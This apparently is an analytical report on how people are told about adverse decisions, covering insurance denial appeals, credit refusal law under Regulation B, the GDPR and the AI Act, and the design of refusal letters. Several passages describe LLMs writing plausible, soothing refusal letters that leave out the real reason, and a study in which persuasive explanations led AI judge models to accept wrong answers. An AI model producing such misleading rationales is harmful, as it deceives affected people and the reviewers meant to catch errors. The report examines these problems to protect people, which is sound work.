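A random sample of denials avoids the selection problem if it includes those nobody appealed. Federal reviewers working on HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, according to the physical therapists' association APTA (2022). Experts judged 13% of the prior authorization denials and 18% of the payment denials to be mistaken. The insurers had applied clinical criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, asked for unnecessary documents, or made errors in manual or computerised review.

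The industry group AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small", according to a legal commentary co-written by Pandya. The sample covered 247 prior authorization requests from one week in June 2019, and the reviewers had concerns about 33 of them. The margin of error is roughly four percentage points, so the error rate that week was probably between 9% and 18%. AHIP is right that this estimate is imprecise, but even 18% is far below the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed that year, which was more than 80%. The reversal rate can therefore be a very misleading guide to how many denials are wrong.

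The audit also allows a rough estimate of how many wrong denials went unchallenged. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials. If 13% of denials were wrong and every appeal concerned a wrong one, appeals would have covered 58% of wrong denials, so at least 42% would have gone unchallenged. If only 9% of denials were wrong, the minimum falls to 17%. The real share was probably higher, because some people must have appealed correct denials. The estimate is rough because the audit covered one week at 15 insurers, while the appeal rate covers all plans for a year. It also doesn't distinguish people who were persuaded by a denial letter from people who were too ill to respond.

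### naviHealth and the nH Predict lawsuit

The skilled nursing figures have drawn particular attention because of naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of all requests for admission in June 2024. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* treats this as the rate at which contractors' algorithms or AI tools get decisions wrong, but like the other reversal rates, it covers only appealed denials. HHS OIG was more careful, concluding that some patients had been refused necessary care and that the unappealed denials were a cause for concern.

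In a related argument, patients' representatives suing UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, an algorithm used in connection with care after a hospital stay, allege that the company reversed more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of prior authorization denials when patients appealed. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) describes a federal judge's March 2026 order that UnitedHealth hand over documents about the algorithm. Unlike these alleged percentages, the 97% is an official finding, but it concerns a contractor's denials, not nH Predict. The case is about the algorithm's role in the denials and provides no evidence on whether fluent explanations discourage appeals.

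### Why people don't appeal

The Commonwealth Fund asked people why they hadn't appealed. Among those who hadn't appealed a prior authorization denial, 43% doubted that an appeal would make a difference, 34% weren't sure they had the right to one, and 32% didn't know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). People could choose more than one reason.

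People know even less about appealing to someone other than the insurer. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% weren't sure, and 9% thought they had no such right. People who doubt they have this right are sometimes correct, because federal rules limit outside review of private plans' decisions to certain kinds of denial, such as those based on medical necessity.

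An appeal also takes persistence. Sally, a focus group participant in her forties, had checked that her plan would cover an ultrasound, but then received a denial. Each person she called passed her on to someone else, and nobody answered her voicemails for days. Most people who appealed a claim denial and got a decision waited a month or more for it. In the meantime, some participants' doctors or hospitals threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors. Oscar, in his thirties, was busy and worried about his credit record, so he paid for his lab tests himself.

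Illness makes denials harder to challenge, and the patients who most need care may have the least time to appeal. For example, people refused a place in a rehabilitation facility may be recovering from a stroke or brain injury while they wait in hospital. Doctors can appeal for them but often don't. When the American Medical Association asked physicians why, 59% said past experience led them to expect to lose, 52% said they lacked the staff time, and 49% said they had patients whose care couldn't wait (Shryock, 2026, *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?*).

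Nearly nine in ten people in the Commonwealth Fund survey held their insurer responsible for the denial. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, most had named the injury and blamed someone for it, but many of them stopped before claiming.

### How much could the wording matter?

Unlike Aisha, who has heard from no expert except her bank, these patients have a doctor who has already told them that they need the treatment. If John's insurer argues in a polished letter that he has had enough physical therapy, he can weigh that against the opinion of his therapist, who thinks he hasn't. It should therefore be harder to convince a patient than a mortgage applicant that nothing has gone wrong.

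A letter has more room to influence what patients do next. About half of people who are denied don't appeal, and if 43% of those doubt it would help, roughly a fifth of all people denied forgo an appeal at least partly because they expect to lose. A confident medical rationale could enlarge that group, while a sentence on how often appeals succeed could shrink it. But doctors, who deal with insurers all the time, also expect to lose, and they attribute this to experience. Much of patients' pessimism may likewise come from earlier denials or the industry's reputation, which another letter can do little to change.

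Uncertainty about the right to appeal and whom to contact should be easier to fix, and Connecticut has tried. Since January 2023, the state has required insurers it regulates to put a short notice on the first page of a denial. The notice, reproduced in the State of Connecticut's *Laws about Adverse Determination Notices*, begins "This is an insurance DENIAL" and offers free help, with the phone number and email address of the state's Healthcare Advocate.

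The Connecticut Office of the Healthcare Advocate received 3,994 calls and complaints in 2022, according to its *2022 Annual Report*, and 5,000 in 2023. Its *2023 Annual Report* credits the notice with a record caseload for recent years. But in 2023 the state also began rechecking who qualified for Medicaid, for the first time since 2020, and reviewed the coverage of hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom would have called without the notice. Better evidence comes from Barchart's *A couple thought they were stuck with a $70,000 medical bill*, which reports that over the next two years more than 40% of referrals to the office came from people who had received the new wording.

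Although the office received more calls, the amount it saved consumers fell from over $6.7 million in 2022 to over $4.5 million in 2023. A few very expensive cases could explain the difference, or the notice may have drawn in people with smaller bills. Formal appeals also remained rare in some plans. NBC Connecticut found that Aetna reported none from its HMO customers in 2023, although it denied 39.4% of their claims.

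Connecticut's experience suggests that a few plain words in a prominent place can get people to ask for help, although every affected letter changed at once, so there is no comparison group. It doesn't show whether a more persuasive explanation of the denial would have kept people from asking, because Connecticut added an offer of help without changing the reasons insurers gave. The surveys and appeal records don't compare differently worded letters.

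### Appeals written with AI

Patients can also use AI to write their appeals. By November 2026 this was ordinary consumer advice, as in the *Time* article *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026). Some companies now draft appeals for patients. One of them helped Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare bile duct cancer, whose insurer had refused to cover a liver transplant. Potter writes that after repeated denials her husband thought there was nothing left to do, but she won approval and received her new liver in May 2026.

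One successful appeal doesn't show that AI caused the reversal. In New York, independent experts overturn nearly half of the denials that reach them, so a service that won half its cases there might be adding nothing. Its customers may also be more determined than most people, or have stronger cases. A fair test would offer drafting help to a random selection of people after a denial and compare how many wrong denials were reversed among those who were offered help and those who weren't, including people who never appealed.

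Drafting help could still do a lot for people who find appeals exhausting. Suppose insurers wrongly deny 100 patients, of whom 50 want to appeal and 30 do. If AI makes the writing so easy that 90% of those who want to appeal do so, the number of appeals rises to 45. But if soothing letters also reduce the number who want to appeal from 50 to 30, only 27 will appeal even with AI help. That is close to the original 30, so an insurer that tracks only the number of appeals would notice little change. Yet 20 people who would have wanted to appeal now believe the letter, and a drafting service can't help them if they don't look for one.

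AI could also reach some of these people through chatbots. A patient who pastes a confusing denial into one, just to find out what it means, may learn that she can appeal or that the insurer overlooked a test. But if she gives the chatbot only the letter, it has no more access to the missing facts than she does.

Doctors are better placed than patients to notice a wrong denial, because they have the medical records and already know why they ordered the treatment. For the 52% who lack staff time, AI could remove that obstacle by drafting the appeal, even if the patient has read the denial letter and given up.

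## What does the law require people to be told?

Laws in the US and the EU entitle people to reasons for some adverse decisions. US lenders that refuse credit must give their reasons, or offer to, without being asked. In the EU, people usually have to ask, but they can get more, including a copy of the data a company holds about them.

Ruth's case is a good test of these laws because her lender's refusal letter gave her short credit history as the reason and left out the missed payments that its software had wrongly recorded.

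### Credit refusals in the US

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending. It gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant she has a right to them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes these notices as a protection against discrimination, because they make lenders commit to a reason.

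The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. These reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

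Lenders can choose how to identify the principal reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people lost an average of 5 points for missed payments and 15 for a short history. Ruth lost 90 and 25, so she was 85 points worse on missed payments and 10 points worse on history. Missed payments would come first on her list of reasons, and the letter she got would be unlawful.

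The interpretation makes no exception for complicated models, though it doesn't mention AI. A lender has to disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how that reason relates to creditworthiness. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone can't meet this duty, even if its LLM can write plausible reasons.

A lawful letter would probably have prompted Ruth to challenge the decision. In the CFPB's example of an applicant with overdue debts, the lender must give "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason for refusal. Ruth has never missed a payment, so she would have known from that reason that something was wrong.

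Aisha would be no better off, because her bank did name the factor it used, her debt-to-income ratio. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The CFPB lets a lender write "length of residence", for instance, instead of "too short a period of residence". So the bank doesn't have to tell her that it recorded a ratio of 47%, or list the debts it counted.

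The ban on leaving out principal reasons would also have helped Daniel. His lender refused him because of both his income and his debts but mentioned only the debts. Under Regulation B, the lender would have had to name both, since each triggered an automatic refusal.

If lenders treated the advice about four reasons as a limit, an applicant who failed five separate requirements could be told about only four, fix all four, and be refused again.

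A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps people check the data. If a lender relied on a credit report, it must tell the applicant that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors with the agency that supplied it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*. The law also covers some decisions about jobs and insurance. If the lender's information about the car loan Aisha paid off came from her credit report, she would find it in her copy.

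If the report was correct and the lender's software misread it, Ruth would find no mistake in her copy. It would show no missed payments and a short history, as she expected. The agency couldn't help her either, because it didn't make the decision and doesn't know the reasons.

Neither law gives an applicant the right to have the lender reconsider. Ruth could complain to the federal agency named in the letter or sue under the ECOA, but she would first need to suspect that the letter was incomplete.

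### The GDPR and the case of CK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to challenge. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let them have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If EU or national law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide safeguards.

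Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data. For decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" narrows these rules considerably, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes. They don't cover a decision that an official really makes, with software as one source of advice. But companies can't always avoid the rules by having another firm calculate the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes SCHUFA, a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

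In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR contains a legally binding right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that it did not.

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and supplied a score that showed very good credit standing. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told her was false.

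The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the assessment used for the refusal differed from the one she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. A company therefore can't meet its duty with a plausible account of how such systems usually work, which is what an LLM tends to produce when given only the outcome.

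The harder question was whether CK should be able to check the explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's requirements. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

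The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a single one can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how a system behaves unless the counterfactual also holds for similar cases.

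The Court was right that few people could use a formula, but a short explanation in plain words is easier to fake. The ruling partly deals with this problem. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person can see. The authority or court can therefore check a disputed explanation even if the person it is about cannot. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases.

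Aisha would benefit more from the right to see her data. The Court treats this right as separate from the right to an explanation and says it exists so that people can check that their data are correct. If Aisha's bank were in the EU, she could ask for her file, find the car loan and have the entry corrected. Ruth could find the missed payments the same way.

CK's experience also shows how slowly the right can work. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision because it believed Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. She went back to court, and the CJEU's ruling came more than five years after her first victory. CK could at least see a contradiction, since people with very good credit aren't usually turned down for a €10 contract, but Ruth's letter contains no such clue.

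These rules may also change. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation. Someone affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers areas including hiring and access to essential services.

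Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help people the GDPR leaves out. According to Kowalski, under the European Commission's draft guidelines a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a human is involved. If a recruiter rejects a candidate because of a score from such a system, the candidate could ask for an explanation even though the recruiter made the final choice.

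It is less clear when people will be able to use this right. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and a July 2026 amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems that matter here. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the delay includes the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

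The amendment also exempts organisations from the AI Act when they use a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale. Read literally, this means an employer could buy a 2026 model of hiring software in 2029 and owe rejected candidates no explanation under Article 86. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

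Credit applicants may never be able to rely on Article 86, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right for credit scoring. The directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision.

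An organisation that buys its software may not know enough about it to explain a decision. Article 13 of the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to provide the information needed to interpret the systems' output, but this duty also starts in December 2027.

### Who would catch Ruth's letter?

The table compares the three main rules.

| | Regulation B | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
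|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Principal reasons, given with the refusal or on request | Procedure and principles actually applied, on request | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision, on request |
| Right to challenge | No right to have the lender reconsider | Human involvement and a right to contest, in most permitted cases | None of its own |
| Accuracy | Reasons must be the actual ones | Explanation must describe what the company actually did, and people can have wrong data corrected | No explicit rule, though the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |
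| Use to Ruth | Her letter breaks the rule | She could learn of the error by asking | Probably none |

Regulation B covers the fault most directly, because the lender breaks the law as soon as it sends the letter. Federal examiners could discover this violation without hearing from Ruth, by comparing a sample of refusal letters with the scoring records and finding that missed payments lowered her score by 90 points but aren't mentioned in her letter. To learn that the refusal itself was wrong, they would also have to compare the scoring records with the original credit report, or make the lender send Ruth a proper letter and wait for her to object.

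Under the GDPR, the fault would probably come to light only if Ruth asked for her data or an explanation. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, so they could investigate on their own initiative. But they would need a reason to pick Ruth's lender, and a lender whose letters satisfy its customers gets few complaints.

If Ruth did ask, the lender might send her a second explanation written by the same LLM with the same omission. That would break the law under the CJEU's ruling, but she would be no more likely to notice the omission than before. The copy of her data would be a better safeguard, because she can compare it with what she knows about her payments.

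### Persuasive wording

None of these rules limits how persuasive an explanation can be. The CFPB lets lenders use "any words or phrases" that describe the action they have taken. The GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and an LLM can easily write that way. Aisha's bank could keep every sympathetic phrase in its letter, as long as it also gave the real reason. General laws against misleading customers might apply if a bank knew that its letter would deceive people, but Aisha's bank believes its own figures.

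Under EU law, a lawyer could argue more strongly that a letter discouraging justified challenges defeats the purpose of the right to information, even if every word is true. The Court held that the right's main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision effectively. Its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states in a heading that the explanation must enable people "to understand and challenge the automated decision". But the Court tied this purpose to relevant information in a clear form and set no test of what readers do with that information.

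The rules don't require companies to collect such evidence either. A lender could switch to the soothing letter from the first section and leave 200 more wrong refusals unchallenged, with no duty to find out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this gap using Edwards and Veale's 2017 argument that an accurate account of what drove a decision isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

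Górski proposes reading the right to an explanation more broadly. He thinks technical explanations often amount to a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper while the customer learns nothing useful. He wants lenders to also justify their decisions by legal, procedural and social standards. This could help people who complain that a lender used a factor it shouldn't have, because they could compare the decision with the standard.

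A duty to justify decisions could also make matters worse for Ruth. A short credit history is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan, and an LLM could defend it at length without mentioning the missed payments. The duty would protect her only if the lender had to defend the reason it actually used.

The AI Act has one extra rule for chatbots. Since August 2026, suppliers of AI systems that talk directly to people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. So if Aisha discussed her refusal with a bank's chatbot, she should know that she wasn't talking to a person. But the rule doesn't stop the chatbot from telling her that an appeal would be pointless.

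Legislators can control wording more tightly, as Connecticut did with its notice on health insurance denials. The insurer can still follow that notice with as persuasive a defence of the denial as it likes.

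## How should a system tell someone about an adverse decision?

The law leaves Aisha's bank free to write almost any letter that gives the real reason for refusing her. Suppose the bank asks its LLM to put the case for the refusal a little more fully than before:

> Dear Aisha,
>
> Thank you for trusting us with your mortgage application. We have considered your finances carefully, and we cannot offer you a mortgage at this time. Your debt-to-income ratio is above the range in which our customers manage their repayments comfortably. Households with high commitments have less room in their budgets when interest rates or living costs rise, and we would not want to put you under strain. Many applicants in your position succeed after spending six to twelve months reducing their monthly commitments, and we would be delighted to hear from you then.

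Aisha could read this twice without finding anything to check. The bank could send a plainer letter:

> Dear Aisha,
>
> We have refused your mortgage application. You have until 18 January 2027 to ask us to review this decision.
>
> We refuse a mortgage if the applicant's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be more than 43% of monthly income. On our figures, yours would be 47% ($2,820 out of $6,000). You met all our other requirements. We used these figures:
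>
> - Income: $6,000 (your October payslip)
> - New mortgage: $1,750 (our calculation)
> - Car loan: $540 (our records, last updated in March 2026)
> - Student loan: $330 (our records, last updated in November 2026)
> - Credit cards: $200 (our records, last updated in November 2026)
>
> We have not checked whether you still owe these debts. You would meet our limit if your monthly payments were $240 lower, for example because you have already repaid one of the loans.
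>
> You can ask for a review by replying to this letter or calling 555-0142 and telling us which figure is wrong. You do not need proof to start. Someone who played no part in the refusal will check the figure and write to you within 14 days. Last year we reversed one in three of the refusals that applicants asked us to review.
>
> If all the figures are right, you could meet our limit by reducing your monthly payments by $240.

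Aisha paid off her car in the spring, so she would probably question the third figure on the list. The bank can still use an LLM to word such a letter, as long as its decision software supplies the figures and dates.

### The evidence for each change

Instructions for asking for a review have the most direct support. After Connecticut made health insurers put an offer of help on the first page of a denial, many people who had received the new wording contacted the state's advocate. In *Designing for Contestation* (2021), Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of people whose posts social media platforms had removed. Many of the 230 who appealed had received no instructions. Another 245 didn't appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no reply. A phone number and a promise to answer within 14 days should help with both problems, although the survey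 didn't test such a promise.

The evidence for listing the figures is indirect, because no experiment has compared how many refused applicants find mistakes in their records with and without a list. In the maze experiments, explanations helped people reject wrong answers when checking them was easy, and Aisha can check a list of her own debts in a minute. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people what personal information a system used, because people usually know only what they entered themselves. A bank may also hold an old employment status, a duplicate entry in a credit history, or a court record about someone else with the same name.

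People ask for concrete reasons. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. The interviewers showed them a letter in which their city accused them of an illegal holiday rental, then a sheet about the AI system that had flagged them. The sheet listed a weight for each factor, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the weights didn't explain this. One participant, who wanted to hear what they had done wrong, said, "Don't give me these numbers." Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision to check whether they had broken it.

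The second letter contains numbers too, but they are amounts Aisha pays or doesn't pay. Almost all the participants also wanted the letter to be easy to understand, and one suggested putting the details at the end. A lender whose model uses 300 inputs couldn't list them all on one page. It could list the ones that mattered most and offer the complete file on request, but the mistake might be in the inputs it left out, and most people never ask for the file.

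Stating the rule may help less than it seems. In the study of emissions tables, people missed most of the errors they could spot only by understanding a definition, even with the rules on the screen. So Aisha's letter also includes the calculation. It gives the total gap of $240 instead of naming one debt as decisive, because an applicant's file might contain two small mistakes that change the decision only when combined.

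The evidence is mixed on whether the sentence about what the bank hasn't checked will help. Readers trust an answer less when an LLM expresses doubt about it, but the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions even after a general warning that the aid could err. The letter's warning is more specific because it tells Aisha which facts to check, and it is reasonable to guess that this will lead her to check them.

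Some of the other changes are based only on reasoning. Giving the date of each record should make an old entry look suspicious. Many patients who don't appeal an insurance denial think an appeal would be pointless. Publishing the success rate of appeals should encourage people who think this, but it could discourage applicants at a bank that reverses one refusal in 50. Putting the advice last should lead applicants to check the figures before they start cutting their spending.

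The plainer letter also leaves out the bank's concern for Aisha's welfare. In the study of blocked purchases, fewer customers contacted the company when it added a statement of purpose, although that result is hard to trust. There is better evidence that extra sentences make readers more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. The letter can still be polite. People value respect from those who decide about them, and nothing suggests that a line such as "we know this is disappointing" would stop Aisha from noticing the car loan.

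The letter creates a risk for the bank, because it also tells a dishonest applicant that he needs $240 less debt. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) mentions that openness can conflict with a system's ability to resist manipulation. The bank can limit this risk by asking for evidence before it reverses a refusal, while still letting people start a review without any.

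### Should the letter defend the decision?

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, would want the letter to say more about why the bank has its limit. They argue that people see an automated system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, and therefore ask why a result is right as well as how the system reached it. A list of debts doesn't explain why the result is right. An applicant who thinks a fixed limit is unfair to someone who has never missed a payment needs to know the limit's purpose before she can argue against it. The reasons can also help her choose where to complain. Once an institution has stated its standards, people can hold it to them. If it claims its algorithm is neutral about race and a decision looks biased, the person should be able to trigger a review.

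However, a one-sided case for the decision may discourage people who ought to challenge it. Kolářová and Schmude themselves expect justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept for people who share the institution's aims. Aisha shares these aims, since she doesn't want a mortgage she can't afford. But she objects to a wrong entry in her file, and a good argument for the limit could distract her from it. The studies of online explanations by Tomaino and colleagues support this concern, because participants thought a worthy purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued it by unfair means.

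Some of the disagreement comes from the word "justification". Kolářová and Schmude use it for an account of the norms and values behind a system, and exclude text that a model generates to rationalise a single decision. They would therefore not defend Aisha's first letter. They also want justifications to include several points of view and to invite opposition. One of their two examples concerns a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The example gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency says guided the system. They suggest that another sheet could describe whether the system meets those principles. Without that sheet, the list would be close to the one-sided case that critics fear.

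No one has directly tested either position. Kolářová and Schmude cite a project by Lee and colleagues in which community members helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The participants chose which values it should prioritize, and were then more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. This may not apply to Aisha, who only receives a letter and had no part in writing the rules.

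The interviews about holiday rentals are consistent with a compromise. Participants said they would accept the warning if they had broken the rules and the city showed them both its justification and its evidence. The evidence would let an innocent person object. Huang and Grote also point out that justifying a model's use on a whole population may require different information from helping one person understand and act on a decision about her. The bank's letter could therefore explain the purpose of the 43% limit in one sentence and use the rest for Aisha's figures, with the arguments for the limit and its error rates on a separate page.

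It could also include the best case against its own decision:

> You have not missed a payment in seven years, and your current rent is higher than the new mortgage payment would be. Our limit takes neither into account.

This would give Aisha something to argue even if every figure on the list were right. Freiesleben and colleagues think overlooked evidence of this kind is among the grounds on which a decision maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision. But the addition wouldn't reveal that the car loan isn't real, because an LLM reading the same file would assume it was. It might also lead more people to challenge correct decisions. If the bank wrote both cases in equally fluent prose, applicants might become more willing to appeal without getting better at telling whether they should. Two short facts are safer than a persuasive argument because the applicant can judge them.

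The bank also has little incentive to make a strong case against its own decision. It could still benefit from writing that case before it sends the letter, and having an employee review refusals where the case is strong. One participant in the holiday rental study by Yurrita and colleagues wanted something similar, with city employees challenging the AI's result before anyone received a letter. The idea of giving people the best case against a decision is based only on reasoning.

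### What the reviewer should see

Once Aisha writes back, the bank's reviewer will probably find the refusal, the explanation and her reply in the same folder. A persuasive explanation could then mislead the reviewer instead of Aisha.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in 14 AI models that judged other systems' answers. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied the accompanying explanation, which could be an ordinary justification written afterwards, the reasoning that an LLM produced along with its answer, or a deliberately persuasive argument. The table shows the average share of answers that the judges rejected.

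| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plausible explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that AI judges rejected by about 13 percentage points, and ordinary explanations lowered it as much as persuasive ones. Explanations that gave no support for the particular answer didn't have this effect. Judges were misled even on a set of easy questions that they answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. Persuasive arguments lowered the share of planted wrong answers they rejected on these questions from 84% to 77%. The effect was larger in open models than in proprietary ones, and two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw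 an explanation.

These results suggest that a reviewer should record a decision before seeing the explanation. But the judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw an explanation. In signal detection terms, explanations moved the judges' criterion towards acceptance and had no clear effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hiding the explanation may therefore make reviewers reverse more of both wrong and correct refusals.

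Suppose reviewers behaved like these judges on 1,800 appeals, 600 of them against wrong refusals. Without an explanation, they would reverse about 254 of the wrong refusals and 280 of the right ones. With an ordinary justification, they would reverse 178 and 151. They would make fewer mistakes overall (573 instead of 625), but 76 more people would be left with a wrong refusal. Hiding the explanation from reviewers is better if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a mistaken approval, which is more likely for urgent medical treatment than for a loan. Reviewers could also record a first decision before reading the explanation, and write down what changed their minds if they then decide differently. That might prevent some of the mistaken reversals.

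Cai and colleagues tried a weaker remedy on ten of the judges, which still received persuasive arguments. Telling them to answer the question themselves first raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with the arguments alone, and telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. Results varied by judge. Human reviewers may not respond the same way, but the people in earlier experiments who committed to an answer before seeing an AI's advice seldom switched to a wrong one.

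None of this would help a reviewer who sees only the bank's file. She would add up the same five figures and get 47% again. She needs Aisha's reply, a way to check it with the car lender, and permission to correct the record.

LLMs can also handle the review. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, had LLMs grade more than 850 exam submissions by programming students and then answer 185 appeals. The answering model received the question, the marking scheme, the student's work, the first evaluation and the student's objection. The grade changed in 74% of cases. Having the first evaluation evidently didn't prevent the LLM from changing grades, but the 74% doesn't show how reliable the reviews were. The students could look at their exam papers and may have appealed only clear mistakes, or the LLM may have accepted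 objections too easily.

### What people want from a review

People can value a review even if it corrects few mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. Offering a human review after a rejection made participants 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and offering a meaningful explanation made them 12.8 points more likely. Having a human make the initial decision made them about 27 points more likely, nearly the same effect as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%.

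Offering an appeal made a system more attractive to participants by about the same amount whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people valued appeals mainly for correcting errors, the offer should have mattered more when errors were more common. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedures partly for their own sake. But they didn't tell participants how well the review worked, so some may have doubted that it would catch many errors. Either way, a company could win applicants over with a review that almost never changes a decision, so their approval isn't a good measure of whether the review works.

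People generally prefer a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found that this preference is stronger among people who want more control over their lives, and suggest that people expect a human to be easier to influence. In workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, participants saw AI as rigid and wanted what the researchers call "negotiability", the chance to go beyond the formal criteria. But rejected borrowers in another study, cited by Wang and colleagues, cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

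A reviewer who can bend the rules is useful to someone with unusual circumstances, but is also easier for an articulate applicant to sway. Aisha only needs a loan removed from a list. That doesn't require bending the rules, and software with access to the car lender's records might do it faster than a person.

Involving a human doesn't always make a system look fairer. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports one study that found no evidence of an effect on perceived fairness and a later one that found a positive effect. In the later research, people's views also depended on who made the decision, what type of model was used and where the data came from.

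### The cost of more appeals

A letter that makes it easier to appeal may lead to more appeals. In the first section's invented figures, the letter listing each debt led to fewer appeals than no explanation did, because it deterred so many people who had been correctly refused. A real lender can't count on the same result, and may want to discourage hopeless appeals in some other way.

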